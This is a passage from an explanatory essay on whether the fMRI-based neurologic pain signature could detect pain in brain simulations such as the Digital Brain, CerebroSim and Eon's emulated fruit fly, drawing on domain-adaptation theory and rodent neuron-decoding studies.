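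To save a great deal of computing time, Lu and colleagues did the initial fitting on a network of 200 million neurons with an average of 100 synapses each. They built larger versions by drawing new synaptic strengths from the fitted distributions, and they report that these networks produced highly consistent BOLD signals. Two networks of different sizes, with no individual neuron in common, can therefore match the same scan, so a close match in BOLD is weak evidence of a match in spikes. It is also unclear how large a network produced the picture ratings, so we cannot assume that they came from 86 billion neurons.

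### The regions below the cortex

During the picture task, the correlation between simulated and real BOLD averaged 0.53 across the whole brain. It reached 0.79 in the cerebellum but only 0.37 in the subcortex and 0.35 in the brainstem. A correlation of 0.35 means the simulated signal accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the real one.

The NPS depends on several structures in these poorly fitted areas. Besides the thalamus and the periaqueductal grey, *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo* lists the midbrain and the amygdala among the parts of the signature whose activity rises with a harmful stimulus. An NPS score for the Digital Brain would therefore partly reflect regions where the simulation barely followed the man's brain.

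These regions might match the scans better for a burn than they did for pictures. Lu and colleagues found that a region's fit depended heavily on how many connections it had to the visual input area (r = 0.68). A team simulating a burn by the same method would probably feed the reconstructed currents into the thalamus or the insula, and those regions would then match the scans closely. But the improvement would come from the fitting, as the 0.98 in the visual cortex did.

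A single setting can determine whether a signal reaches distant regions. In *Optimal signal transmission and timescale diversity in a model of human brain*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a reduced version of the Fudan model, which replaces the individual neurons in each of 378 regions with averages. They sent a pulse lasting a tenth of a second into the primary visual cortex and varied the strength of all connections between regions together. At a strength of 41.8, the best value, the response persisted in area 46, far forward in the prefrontal cortex. It died away rapidly on the way there at 36.0 and at 42.8, which is only about 2 percent above the best value.

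The signal from a simulated burn could fade in the same way before it reached the insula or the cingulate cortex. The NPS score would then be low, and the operators might conclude that the burn did not hurt, when the score was low only because they had set the connections slightly too strong. They could catch this mistake by following the signal from region to region before calculating a score.

### Larger and more detailed simulations

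Newer simulations surpass the Digital Brain in size or biological detail, but none would make a better subject for the NPS. The largest, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses and runs on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Like the Fudan team, Feng and colleagues set the number of neurons in each voxel from an anatomical scan and the connections between voxels from a diffusion scan. They drew synaptic strengths and delays at random from normal distributions. The strengths never change, because they think there is too little biological evidence to model learning across the whole brain.

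CerebroSim does not have to store its synapses. When a neuron fires, the software can regenerate that neuron's connections from a random seed, use them, and discard them. This saves a great deal of memory, and it works because the individual synapses contain no measured data. In an emulation of a particular person, each synapse would have to match one in that person's brain.

Feng and colleagues designed their model to reproduce resting activity in a healthy brain and in one with epilepsy, using random background spikes to sustain the activity. They show the firing of 5,638 neurons from the primary somatosensory cortex, which in people responds to touch and painful heat. The simulated neurons are not responding to anything on the skin. Because every neuron belongs to a voxel, an operator could add a forward model and calculate an NPS score, but the score would describe a network at rest with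 random synaptic strengths.

Feng and colleagues also describe a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses and ran on 145,728 computing nodes. Its neurons are "biophysical", meaning their equations represent more of the cell's electrical machinery than an integrate-and-fire unit does. Its wiring cannot be copied from any one mouse, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain synapse by synapse. Schons thinks recent advances could make that possible in about five years for $100 million. The model has no thalamus or brainstem to bring in signals from nociceptors, and the NPS weights fit only a human brain.

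### The fruit fly

Researchers have mapped the wiring of the adult fruit fly's brain neuron by neuron with electron microscopes. In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The emulation has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to company figures reported in The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. According to Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload*, the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the fly's behaviour. In the company's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, and eats.

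Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest, describing the project as a combination of existing brain and body models. The connections come from the real fly, while machine-learning software inferred which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. The simulated neurons are integrate-and-fire units, and the model includes almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger.

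Much of the visible behaviour comes from outside the simulated brain. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Eon uses a handful of them to signal actions such as turning or grooming. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then move the legs. Eon's team chose by hand how strongly each of these neurons affects the body. The team also calls the visual system's activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

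Several people who take brain emulation seriously objected to the publicity. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* warns of "Science by Press Release" and calls for careful definitions and agreed tests of success. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* also rejects the claim. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon, who had told the company not to claim it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

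*The digital sphinx* connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the links between them to produce walking movements. One reviewer thought the paper's main purpose was to counter Eon's claims. If training can make a worm's nervous system walk a fly's body, lifelike walking is poor evidence that a simulated brain works like a fly's. The Digital Brain has a similar weakness, because its fitted currents and synaptic strengths can produce the right BOLD signal from the wrong neural activity.

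Eon built on a brain model that a group at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2024. The evidence for that model is better because it comes from comparing individual simulated neurons with real ones, which is a stricter test than watching a virtual fly walk. Schons reports that when researchers fed the model simulated sugar signals, its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, although they had silenced most of the virtual brain to avoid interference.

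Eon's account mentions taste, smell, touch and vision as inputs, but no nociceptors. Adding them might make the fly flee from heat, but the NPS still couldn't be applied, because a fly has no insula or thalamus. Its whole brain contains about a sixth as many neurons as a single cortical voxel of the full-size Digital Brain.

The model with the most accurate wiring currently has none of the brain regions the NPS requires. Modelers have had to guess nearly all of the synapses in the models that do include those regions.

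| Simulation | Copied from a real brain | Guessed, borrowed or tuned | Input from nociceptors | Could the NPS score it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | One man's grey matter and fibre pathways | Individual connections, synaptic strengths, circuits within voxels | None; the picture task used currents inferred from scans | Yes, but with a poor fit below the cortex |
| CerebroSim | Grey matter and fibre pathways from scans | Individual connections, synaptic strengths and delays | None; it simulates rest | Only after adding a forward model, and the score would mean little |
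| Fugaku mouse cortex | No individual mouse's complete wiring | At least part of the wiring | No thalamus or brainstem to carry it | No, because the weights fit a human brain |
| Eon's fruit fly | Connections between about 140,000 neurons | Transmitters, neuron dynamics, links to the body | None; taste, smell, touch and vision only | No, because it has no corresponding regions |

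## When does a pain classifier fail on brains unlike those it was trained on?

Future emulations may have the regions and synapses that today's simulations lack, but the NPS could still fail on them because Wager's team fitted it to people. Spam filters have the same problem. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) describes a filter trained on current users' email and then given to a new user. The new user's messages look different, but the filter may still work if people generally agree on what spam is.

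The source domain is the training cases and their correct labels, and the target domain is the new cases and their correct labels. For the NPS, the source is the volunteers' activation maps and the pain they reported. The target is the maps computed from an emulation and whatever pain the emulation feels.

### Three kinds of domain shift

In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the amount of pain that goes with any given input does not. Suppose a hospital uses the NPS to score patients whose burns hurt far more than anything the 2013 volunteers felt. Their activation maps would be more extreme than the training maps, but a given map might still indicate as much pain as it would in a volunteer. Nobody has tested the NPS's weights on such maps, so it could still fail.

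In a label shift, pain becomes more or less common. When Wager and colleagues compared painful heat with warmth in study 3, half the maps came from painful heat, and about 80 percent of those above the 1.40 cut-off were painful. Now suppose operators score an emulation continuously, and it is in pain during only 1 percent of the maps. At the same sensitivity (85 percent) and specificity (78 percent), the classifier would raise 85 correct alarms and 2,178 false ones per 10,000 maps. Fewer than 4 percent of the alarms would be correct, even if the emulation's brain worked exactly like a volunteer's.

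The relation between activity and pain can also differ between brains, so that the same activity map accompanies pain in one brain but not in another. Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift. The patients with congenital insensitivity to pain may be an example, since their "pain matrix" responded almost normally to stimuli that did not hurt them.

If x is an activation map and y is whether the brain is in pain, a covariate shift changes P(x), a label shift changes P(y), and posterior drift changes P(y | x), the probability of pain given the map. The categories overlap, and an emulation could differ from the volunteers in all three ways.

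### A limit on the error

Ben-David and colleagues prove a limit on how badly a classifier can do in a new domain. Its error on the target is at most its error on the source, plus a distance between the domains, plus the error of the best rule for both:

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here h is a rule that sorts maps into painful and painless, such as "painful if the NPS score exceeds 1.40". The rule misclassifies a share εₛ(h) of maps from people and a share εₜ(h) of maps from the emulation. The full theorem has another term for the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of maps to estimate the distance.

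The distance d depends on the family of rules that researchers are considering, such as all weighted sums with a cut-off. For each pair of rules in the family, researchers can compare how often the two disagree on human maps with how often they disagree on the emulation's maps. The largest difference between these two rates, across all pairs, is ½d. Suppose two rules differ only in their cut-offs, 1.00 and 1.40, so they disagree only about maps that score in between. If 5 percent of human maps but 60 percent of the emulation's maps fall in that range, ½d is at least 0.55.

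The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve, meaning its error on people plus its error on the emulation.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On the emulation, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. The rate at which they disagree on the emulation is at most ½d higher than the rate on people. On people, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their errors on people. The error of h on the emulation is therefore at most its error on people, plus the errors of h* on both domains, plus ½d.

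Operators could estimate the distance between human and synthetic maps without pain labels by training a second classifier to tell the two apart. The more accurate this classifier was, the larger the estimated distance would be. Ben-David and colleagues tried this on Amazon reviews, training classifiers to recognise favourable reviews of one type of product and testing them on reviews of clothing. The classifiers made more errors when the estimated distance was larger. However, the distances for books and DVDs were so large that the bound gave no useful limit on the error.

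Synthetic maps might differ even more from human ones. If a simple classifier could tell every synthetic map from every human one, perhaps because the synthetic maps lacked scanner noise, ½d would reach its maximum of 1 and any error rate would satisfy the bound. The NPS might still work on the synthetic maps, because the bound describes the worst case.

### Why the last term needs labelled cases

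To estimate λ, the operators would have to count a rule's mistakes on runs of the emulation that they already know to be painful or painless. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough such cases would not need to adapt a classifier from another domain. They assumed λ was negligible for product reviews because words of praise mean much the same for a book and a frying pan. The equivalent assumption for pain is that the same pattern of activity goes with pain in people and emulations, which is what the operators want to find out.

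λ can be large even when the two domains look identical. As an extreme case, suppose an emulation produces exactly the same maps as a person, half of them during burns, but feels nothing. The distance between the domains is then zero. Suppose also that the classifier makes no mistakes on the person. Any rule must give the same answer for identical maps, so for each burn it is wrong about either the person or the emulation. λ is therefore 0.5, and the classifier gets half of the emulation's maps wrong, which can't be detected from the maps alone.

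A better method cannot remove the need for labelled target cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) consider three assumptions: that the distance is small, that λ is small, and that the same input always has the same label in both domains. A classifier will transfer well if the first two hold. If either fails, the third cannot make up for it. For any method without labelled target cases, there is a situation in which it has at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of its answers wrong.

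The assumption that a given map always means the same amount of pain is very weak if no map ever occurs twice. One of their examples uses points on a line. The source contains only odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target contains only even-numbered points, all labelled 1. No point has two labels, so the assumption holds. The points alternate so closely that the distance between the domains is tiny, yet a rule that is perfect on the source gets almost every target point wrong. Activation maps have so many voxels that an emulation's map would probably never exactly match a person's.

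### Shifts that researchers have already met in people

Changing the scanner had a fairly small effect on the NPS. When Wager and colleagues moved from a 1.5-tesla scanner to a 3-tesla one for study 2, the re-estimated cut-off was 1.32, about 6 percent below the original 1.40. Some of that change may have come from the experiment, since study 2 used the same six temperatures for everyone instead of adjusting them to each volunteer. The choice of comparison affected the cut-off more. On the 3-tesla scanner, the best cut-off for separating clear pain from heat near the pain threshold was 2.50. Wager and colleagues expect clinical use to require calibration across people, scanning protocols and research sites, and they think pain in different parts of the body, or from different causes, may need separate signatures.

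Newborns differ more from the original volunteers and, like the emulation, cannot report pain. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* compared brain responses to pinprick-like stimuli on the left foot in 10 adults and two groups of babies, 37 in total, who were three or four days old on average. The adults rated the strengths used on the babies as mildly painful. At the stronger of the two levels used on babies, the NPS responded in both infant groups and, on average, matched their activation maps about as well as it matched the adults'. SIIPS1, the signature meant to capture pain that the NPS misses, responded in the adults but not in the babies.

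Regions with negative weights accounted for much of the difference. During the stimulus, activity in these regions fell in adults but rose in babies. The researchers suggest that inhibition or attention networks may be immature in newborns. The babies' blood response may also have differed from an adult's, although the analysis used a response curve measured in newborns. If only the blood response differs, the babies' neurons may respond much as an adult's do, but if the neurons also respond differently, the relation between activity and pain may have changed too.

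In the earlier three-voxel example, the burn still scores higher than the warmth after such a reversal, but by 0.2 instead of 0.8. The weights were 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. The burn map (2, 1, −1) scored 1.5, and the warmth map (1, 1, 0.5) scored 0.7. Reversing the sign of the third voxel's value in both maps lowers the burn's score to 1.1 and raises the warmth's to 0.9.

A significant NPS response does not prove that the babies felt pain. The researchers checked the adults' scans, but not the babies', against signatures for other experiences, such as social rejection and seeing someone else in pain. They say more control conditions are needed to show that the NPS in newborns is specific to pain.

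### Pain that lasts

Wager's team fitted the NPS to responses to ten seconds of painful heat, but a sore back can hurt for hours without a clear beginning or end. *Behavioral assessment of pain in rodents* (Li, Bao and Chen, 2026) distinguishes pain evoked by a stimulus from spontaneous pain, which can come from inflammation or from damaged nerves that fire on their own. It cites clinical evidence that tests of evoked pain alone cannot reliably tell painful nerve damage from painless nerve damage.

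Researchers have built a separate fMRI marker for sustained pain, the Tonic Pain Signature (ToPS). They scanned volunteers while capsaicin-rich hot sauce burned their tongues. ToPS uses functional connectivity, meaning how closely the BOLD signals of different brain regions rise and fall together. In 48 new people, ToPS scores correlated with changes in how much each person wanted to avoid the experience, with an average correlation of 0.51. ToPS also distinguished the hot sauce from a bitter taste and from an unpleasant smell with 85 percent accuracy. The NPS performed poorly on this kind of sustained pain.

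The NPS might have done badly because it uses activation instead of connectivity, or because Wager's team trained it on brief pain. The researchers therefore trained another connectivity model on burns lasting 12.5 seconds. The correlation between its predictions and sustained pain was only 0.19, so the type of pain matters even when the type of measurement is the same.

ToPS transferred unevenly to back pain. In 53 patients with fairly recent back pain, its score correlated with overall severity at 0.59 while they rated their pain in the scanner, but at 0.09 while they rested. In 20 patients with chronic back pain, the resting correlation was 0.56. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation* (Motzkin, Kanungo and colleagues, 2023) reports that brain responses to spontaneous changes in chronic pain vary widely between people, which makes transfer harder.

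The operators' comparison of a burn with warmth could miss sustained pain. If a flawed scan left some simulated nociceptors firing constantly, the emulation might hurt in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other would remove the pain they shared. Operators could instead calculate ToPS, which uses correlations between regions, from synthetic BOLD. Multiplying a region's signal by a constant does not change these correlations, so ToPS avoids part of the problem with units. But ToPS depends on timing, and a region's correlations would change if the forward model made its blood response too slow.

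A signature's accuracy in its original group is a poor guide to how well it will transfer. In *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) used the same 59 people to build one signature for accepting negative emotions and another for reinterpreting their cause, which were 78 and 83 percent accurate in that group. In another group of 45 people, the reinterpretation signature reached 76 percent, while the acceptance signature fell to 44 percent, no better than guessing. But those 45 people had mentally distanced themselves from unpleasant pictures, which is not quite the same as accepting the emotion, so the low figure may mean that the acceptance signature is specific to acceptance, not that it transfers badly. Researchers can consider that explanation because they know what they asked the volunteers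 to do, whereas the operators of an emulation do not know what it feels.

### What could go wrong in an emulation

The table shows how various changes to both maps in the three-voxel example affect the results of the fixed 1.40 cut-off and of a forced choice between the two maps.

| Change to both maps | Burn score | Warmth score | Cut-off of 1.40 | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.7 | Correct | Correct |
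| Every value multiplied by 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 | Misses the burn | Correct |
| Every value raised by 1.2 | 2.22 | 1.42 | Calls warmth painful | Correct |
| First voxel missing | 0.5 | 0.2 | Misses the burn | Correct |
| First voxel reversed | −0.5 | −0.3 | Misses the burn | Wrong |
| First and third voxels swapped | −0.6 | 0.35 | Misses the burn | Wrong |

A forward model that makes every response 40 percent too small would shrink the maps by the same proportion, so only the fixed cut-off would fail, as with the halved maps earlier.

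Baseline activity that is too low could raise every value. An emulation without a body receives no signals from a heart, gut or muscles unless its builders supply them, so it might be unnaturally quiet at rest. Any later activity would then look like a larger response than it is. In the table, this error pushes the score for harmless warmth just above the cut-off. Forced choice still works because the error is the same in both maps.

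Forced choice depends only on the difference between the burn and warmth maps, which is (1, 0, −1.5) in the original example. With the NPS weights, the burn scores 0.8 higher than the warmth, with 0.5 coming from the first voxel and 0.3 from the third. If the first voxel's difference changes sign, its contribution becomes −0.5 and the burn scores 0.2 lower than the warmth. A region's response could be reversed because the forward model is faulty, for example if it treats inhibition incorrectly, or because the emulation's circuits really do respond in the opposite direction.

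Leaving out a brain region does more damage than the table shows, because the table covers only the effect of removing one voxel while the others stay the same. In an emulation, the remaining regions would lose the missing region's input, and their responses could weaken or even reverse. Leaving out the body could have similar effects, since a person who feels a burn may tense their muscles, which send signals back to the brain.

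**Running speed.** The Digital Brain runs so slowly that a ten-second burn would appear to last between 11 and 20 minutes if the forward model used the computer's clock. If the operators measure everything in simulated time instead, the emulation's overall speed need not affect the score. The problem is harder when some processes run at the wrong speed relative to others. For example, leaving out synaptic delays makes signals arrive too early and could change which neurons fire together.

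Operators can also put an emulation into states that no living brain enters. They could activate every simulated nociceptor at once, block one type of receptor completely, or save the emulation's state during a burn and restart it later. The limits on a living brain's energy supply would not restrain the emulation's activity unless the builders included them. The NPS also has no maximum score. In the toy example, runaway activity with the map (5, 5, 5) scores 3.0, twice the burn's score, although its pattern looks nothing like the burn's.

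The first emulation anyone wants to test may well be of a mouse. If software stretched the mouse's brain to fit the human template, the NPS would produce a number, but many of its weights would fall on the wrong structures, much as they do when two voxels in the table are swapped. The operators could instead match regions by name, applying the weights from the human insula to the mouse's insula. That assumes corresponding regions respond to pain alike, which was not true of every region even between human babies and adults.

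### Recalibration

Recalibration can correct a score when every response is too strong or too weak by the same factor. Suppose harmless warmth scored 0.7 in the original person but scores 0.42 in the emulation. Multiplying the emulation's scores by 0.7/0.42, or 1.67, restores the burn's score from 0.9 to 1.5. The same method would give the wrong result if a baseline error had instead added 0.72 to every score. Warmth would then score 1.42, so the operators would multiply by 0.49, which would lower the burn's score from 2.22 to 1.09, below the cut-off. They would need at least two harmless conditions with known human scores to distinguish an error of scale from an error in the baseline.

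Other methods try to make the training data and the new data more alike without using labels. For example, operators could retrain the classifier, giving more weight to the human maps that most resemble the emulation's. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues analyse two situations with the same labelled training data and unlabelled new data. Given enough data, this re-weighting cuts the error from 100 percent to zero in one situation and raises it from zero to 100 percent in the other. Operators cannot tell from the available data which situation they are in.

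Forcing the emulation's scores to have the same distribution as human scores has a similar weakness. Suppose half of the human maps come from people in pain, but the emulation is in pain in 80 percent of its runs. If operators adjust its scores so that only half exceed the cut-off, as in the human data, they will misclassify at least 30 percent of the runs as pain-free.

Labelled cases from the emulation would help, if the operators could obtain them. Ben-David and colleagues calculate how best to combine such cases with source data. For a classifier with about 1,600 adjustable weights and two fairly distant domains, about 3,130 labelled target cases are enough to make the source data useless, however plentiful. Choosing a new cut-off for the NPS should take far fewer cases, because it adjusts only one number. But a new cut-off would not correct the NPS's ranking of cases if some of the responses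 had reversed.

### Checks before scoring

Before calculating a score, operators could check whether a map resembles the human maps. The runaway map (5, 5, 5) scores high because its activity is strong everywhere, but its cosine similarity to the NPS weights is only 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the burn and 0.76 for the warmth. Checking each region separately could catch reversed responses that don't show in the total score.

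These checks can raise false alarms. Synthetic BOLD may look unusual only because it lacks scanner noise, and that absence does not affect what the score means. Operators could add realistic noise before comparing the maps. The checks could also miss a serious problem, since an emulation that produced perfectly human maps but felt nothing would pass every check of this kind.

The operators could test more of the procedure with known control conditions, such as touching the emulation's simulated hand, warming its arm or having it move its fingers, and compare the maps with human scans from the same tasks. If finger tapping raised the NPS score in people but lowered it in the emulation, there would be a fault in the emulation, the forward model or the alignment to the template. The operators should choose conditions that they did not use to tune the emulation, as with the burn itself. An emulation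 without a body could not perform all of these tasks.

Passing the controls would show that the emulation responds normally to touch, warmth and movement, but not that the relation between brain activity and pain had stayed the same.

The operators can also refuse to report a score, and should do so by default for a mouse emulation. To avoid rejecting only the scores they find inconvenient, they could set the rules before simulating the burn. For example, they could require that every major NPS region be present, that the control responses have the right direction, and that the maps fall within the human range.

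After a refusal, operators following Sandberg's policy would keep treating the emulation as something that may be in pain, because a refusal is not evidence that it is comfortable. Refusals would be common for emulations made from flawed scans, which are likely to fail the checks and may also be unable to report pain.

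## Would spikes and synapses give a better pain marker than blood flow?

The operators convert neural activity into a scan only because the NPS takes a scan as input. They could avoid the forward model and its potential errors by looking for pain directly in the spikes and synapses.

### The argument in principle

Suppose X is the full state of the emulation during a burn, including every spike, synaptic current and simulated chemical. B is the synthetic BOLD, and P is how much pain the emulation feels. Information theorists measure how much one quantity reveals about another with mutual information, written I. Because the operators compute B from X,

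I(P; B) ≤ I(P; X)

The best pain marker based on the emulation's spikes and synapses (X) is at least as good as the best one based on its simulated blood flow (B), because anyone who has X can run the forward model to obtain B and calculate any score that depends on B. This is the data processing inequality. The vessel constants in the forward model don't give B an advantage, because they are the same whether or not the emulation is in pain.

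The two amounts of information can differ greatly. In the earlier example, different neurons in a voxel responded to a burn and to a touch, but the average firing rate was the same. If burns and touches are equally common, the average provides zero bits of information about which one occurred, while the spikes provide one bit, which is enough to tell them apart every time.

The inequality applies to the full state, and spikes alone might not be enough. Synaptic activity can drive BOLD even when spiking has stopped, so an operator who kept only the spikes could lose information that synthetic BOLD would include.

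The inequality also compares the best possible markers of each kind. The operators have neither and would have to learn a marker from examples.

### Why more variables can give a worse marker

Suppose an emulation has 86 billion neurons, each with a 50 percent chance of firing in any trial for reasons unrelated to pain. The operators simulate ten burns and ten touches. The chance that a particular neuron fires in all ten burns and none of the touches is one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so about 82,000 neurons would do so by chance. Each would look like a perfect pain detector but would have only a 50 percent chance of being right on the next trial.

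With 50 trials, no single neuron would be likely to match the labels by chance, but the operators would normally combine many neurons. When there are far more neurons than trials, some weighted sum of them will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Wager and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with their 80 maps.

Averaging many neurons gives a classifier less opportunity to fit coincidences. Suppose 10,000 neurons each respond differently to burns and touches, but only by a tenth of the standard deviation of their response across trials, and the neurons vary independently. An operator could average them all equally, or learn a weight for each neuron by subtracting its mean response to touches from its mean response to burns. The table gives the share of new trials that each method would classify correctly, using a cut-off midway between the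 typical scores for a burn and a touch.

| Method | Every neuron fires more during burns | Half fire more and half fire less |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Over 99.9% | 50% |
| Weights learned from 20 trials | 86% | 86% |
| Weights learned from 2,000 trials | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With 20 trials, the learned weights are mostly noise, so they do worse than a plain average when all the neurons change in the same direction. They still do much better when the changes cancel out, which makes the average useless. Whether spikes improve on blood flow therefore depends on how far the neurons' responses to pain cancel out and on how many labelled trials the operators have.

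The operators of an emulation could easily simulate 2,000 burns and touches, though they would need to vary the starting state because identical runs would add no new data. But they would label each trial by its stimulus, and a decoder trained on those labels only detects that a burn has arrived, which the operators already know. They have far fewer trials, if any, with trustworthy labels for pain itself.

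### A decoder that failed on new animals

*Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons* (Lee and Ko, 2026) shows how a cellular decoder can seem to work and then fail on a new brain. It reanalysed recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex of mice, made for an earlier study, *Processing of pain and itch information by modality-specific neurons* (Ko, Jung and colleagues, 2025). The mice received injections of histamine, which made them scratch, or formalin, which made them lick and shake the injected paw. A miniature microscope on each mouse's head filmed a fluorescent protein that brightens when calcium rises in an active neuron.

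Lee and Ko had just over nine minutes of activity from each of 3,160 neurons in 19 mice. They trained a classifier to tell whether a neuron's activity came from an itch recording or a pain recording. They first split the neurons randomly between training and testing, so both sets could include neurons from the same mouse. Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 73 to 75 percent. They then trained on 13 of the 14 mice that had both kinds of neuron and tested on the remaining mouse. Accuracy fell to between 47 and 49 percent, no better than guessing.

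Within each mouse, neurons with similar activity tended to have the same label. But all the itch neurons in a mouse came from the same recording, so their activity may also reflect whatever the mouse was doing, such as a bout of scratching three minutes in. A classifier could learn when the scratching happened and do well on other neurons from that recording without learning anything about itch.

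An operator who trained and tested a decoder on one emulation could make the same mistake. The NPS is less vulnerable because researchers tested it on new people, and because a voxel on the standard template covers roughly the same structure in everyone. A single neuron generally has no exact counterpart in someone else's brain, so a decoder with one weight per neuron could work on copies of the emulation it came from, but operators would need a way to match up the cells before using it on an emulation of another person.

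### What individual cells can distinguish

A classifier can often tell painful heat from harmless heat using the spikes of a few neurons in a rat's brain. Zhang, Manders and colleagues (2017), in *Chronic pain induces generalized enhancement of aversion*, aimed a laser at the hind paws of freely moving rats and recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex. They used a harmless setting (about 40°C) and two painful ones (about 53 and 61°C). A classifier given the spikes distinguished the strongest heat from the harmless heat with 85 percent accuracy, and the two painful levels from each other with 76 percent accuracy. In one session, it distinguished the strongest heat from the harmless heat with 83 percent accuracy using only seven neurons.

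Some of the 85 percent may come from movement, since the rats nearly always withdrew their paws from painful heat and hardly ever from harmless heat. Movement is a less likely explanation for the 76 percent, because the rats withdrew from both painful levels every time and at about the same speed, though they reacted sooner to the stronger one.

The researchers also caused lasting inflammation in one paw and then heated the other. Accuracy fell to 81 percent for the first comparison and 67 percent for the second. Healthy rats preferred a chamber where they had received the weaker painful heat to one where they had received the stronger heat, but rats with an inflamed paw did not. The laser settings were the same, so these neurons seem to reflect something closer to how bad the heat was for the rat than to temperature alone.

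**Harm and reward.** The amygdala, one of the regions whose activity raises the NPS score, contains some neurons that respond to pain and others that respond to reward. For *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018) filmed neurons in the basolateral amygdala of nine mice. Of the active neurons, 15 percent responded to painful heat and 18 percent to drinking sugar water. Only 7 percent of neurons responded both to sugar and to some form of painful stimulation, and the pain and sugar neurons were spatially mixed. A voxel containing both groups might therefore respond about equally to painful heat and to sugar water.

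About a quarter of the neurons responded to at least one of heat, cold and a pin prick. Many of those also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a loud noise, but about 6 percent of all the neurons responded only to natural painful stimuli. This last group would be good candidates for a pain marker, if an emulation has an equivalent group. They might have to be chosen more than once, though, because only 11 percent of the 3,223 neurons that the researchers followed across days kept responding to painful stimuli for more than a week.

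In *Rate and Temporal Coding Mechanisms in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2018), Urien, Xiao and colleagues played rats a tone three seconds before painful heat. Some rats learned to lift the paw in time and others did not. Similar shares of neurons responded in both groups, but the neurons that responded to the heat peaked after 0.75 seconds in the rats that learned and after 2.3 seconds in the rest. In the rats that learned, 15 of 72 neurons switched from firing after the heat to firing before it, compared with 4 of 82 in the others. If operators chose such neurons as a pain marker at the start of training, the marker would later signal pain before any had occurred.

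Brain regions can also respond less than a second apart. Xiao, Martinez and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical Pain Processing in the Rat Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded simultaneously from the anterior cingulate and primary somatosensory cortices in five rats. After a painful laser pulse, the electrical response peaked at 0.64 seconds in the somatosensory cortex and 0.88 seconds in the cingulate. The researchers also looked for spontaneous pain, when a rat twitched or licked its paw between pulses. During these episodes, 367 of the 638 cingulate responses coincided with a somatosensory one. Xiao and colleagues call the episodes "pain-like" because the rat could have been expecting the next pulse in some of them.

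Nerve injury can change the pattern of firing more than its amount. In *Increased burst coding in deep layers of the ventral anterior cingulate cortex*, Kasanetz and Nevian (2021) shocked the hind paws of anaesthetised mice. About half of the cingulate neurons responded in healthy mice (15 of 30) and slightly fewer in mice with a damaged sciatic nerve (13 of 32), with responses of similar size. But the responding neurons fired in rapid bursts in 15.5 percent of trials in the injured mice and 4.4 percent in the healthy mice. The injured mice's neurons also fired about twice as often at rest. An activation map would leave out that increase because it shows only changes from the resting level.

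The next table lists what a voxel containing these cells would probably show.

| Distinction | Where researchers found it | How the cells differ | Likely effect on one voxel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itch or pain | Mouse cingulate cortex | Largely different neurons respond | Similar, if both groups respond equally strongly |
| Painful heat or sugar | Mouse amygdala | Largely different neurons respond | Similar |
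| Anticipation or pain | Rat cingulate cortex | Timing of firing | Responses a few seconds apart run together |
| Healthy or injured nerve | Mouse cingulate cortex | More bursts and more firing at rest | Similar responses to a stimulus |

These are predictions from rodent experiments, none of which compared the cells with a BOLD signal. Patterns across many voxels might also recover some of the information lost in each voxel. For example, if itch neurons were slightly more common in one part of the human cingulate, a weighted map could use the difference. *Supraspinal Circuit Mechanisms Underlying Itch Processing*, a 2026 review, depicts the itch and pain populations as overlapping to different degrees in different regions, and marks the relationship as unclear in some.

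### Where a coarse signal may be enough

Total firing seems to track the strength of a stimulus well. In *Ensemble encoding of nociceptive stimulus intensity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2011) heated the paws of eight rats with laser pulses at six energies and recorded 229 neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, the primary somatosensory cortex and two parts of the thalamus. They compared three measures of the response: the number of neurons that responded, their average firing rate relative to baseline, and their total number of spikes in the second after the pulse. The table gives r², the share of the variation in each measure that a straight-line relationship with laser energy explains.

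| Region | Number of responding neurons | Average firing rate | Total spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | 0.65 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.92 |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Ventral posterolateral thalamus | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

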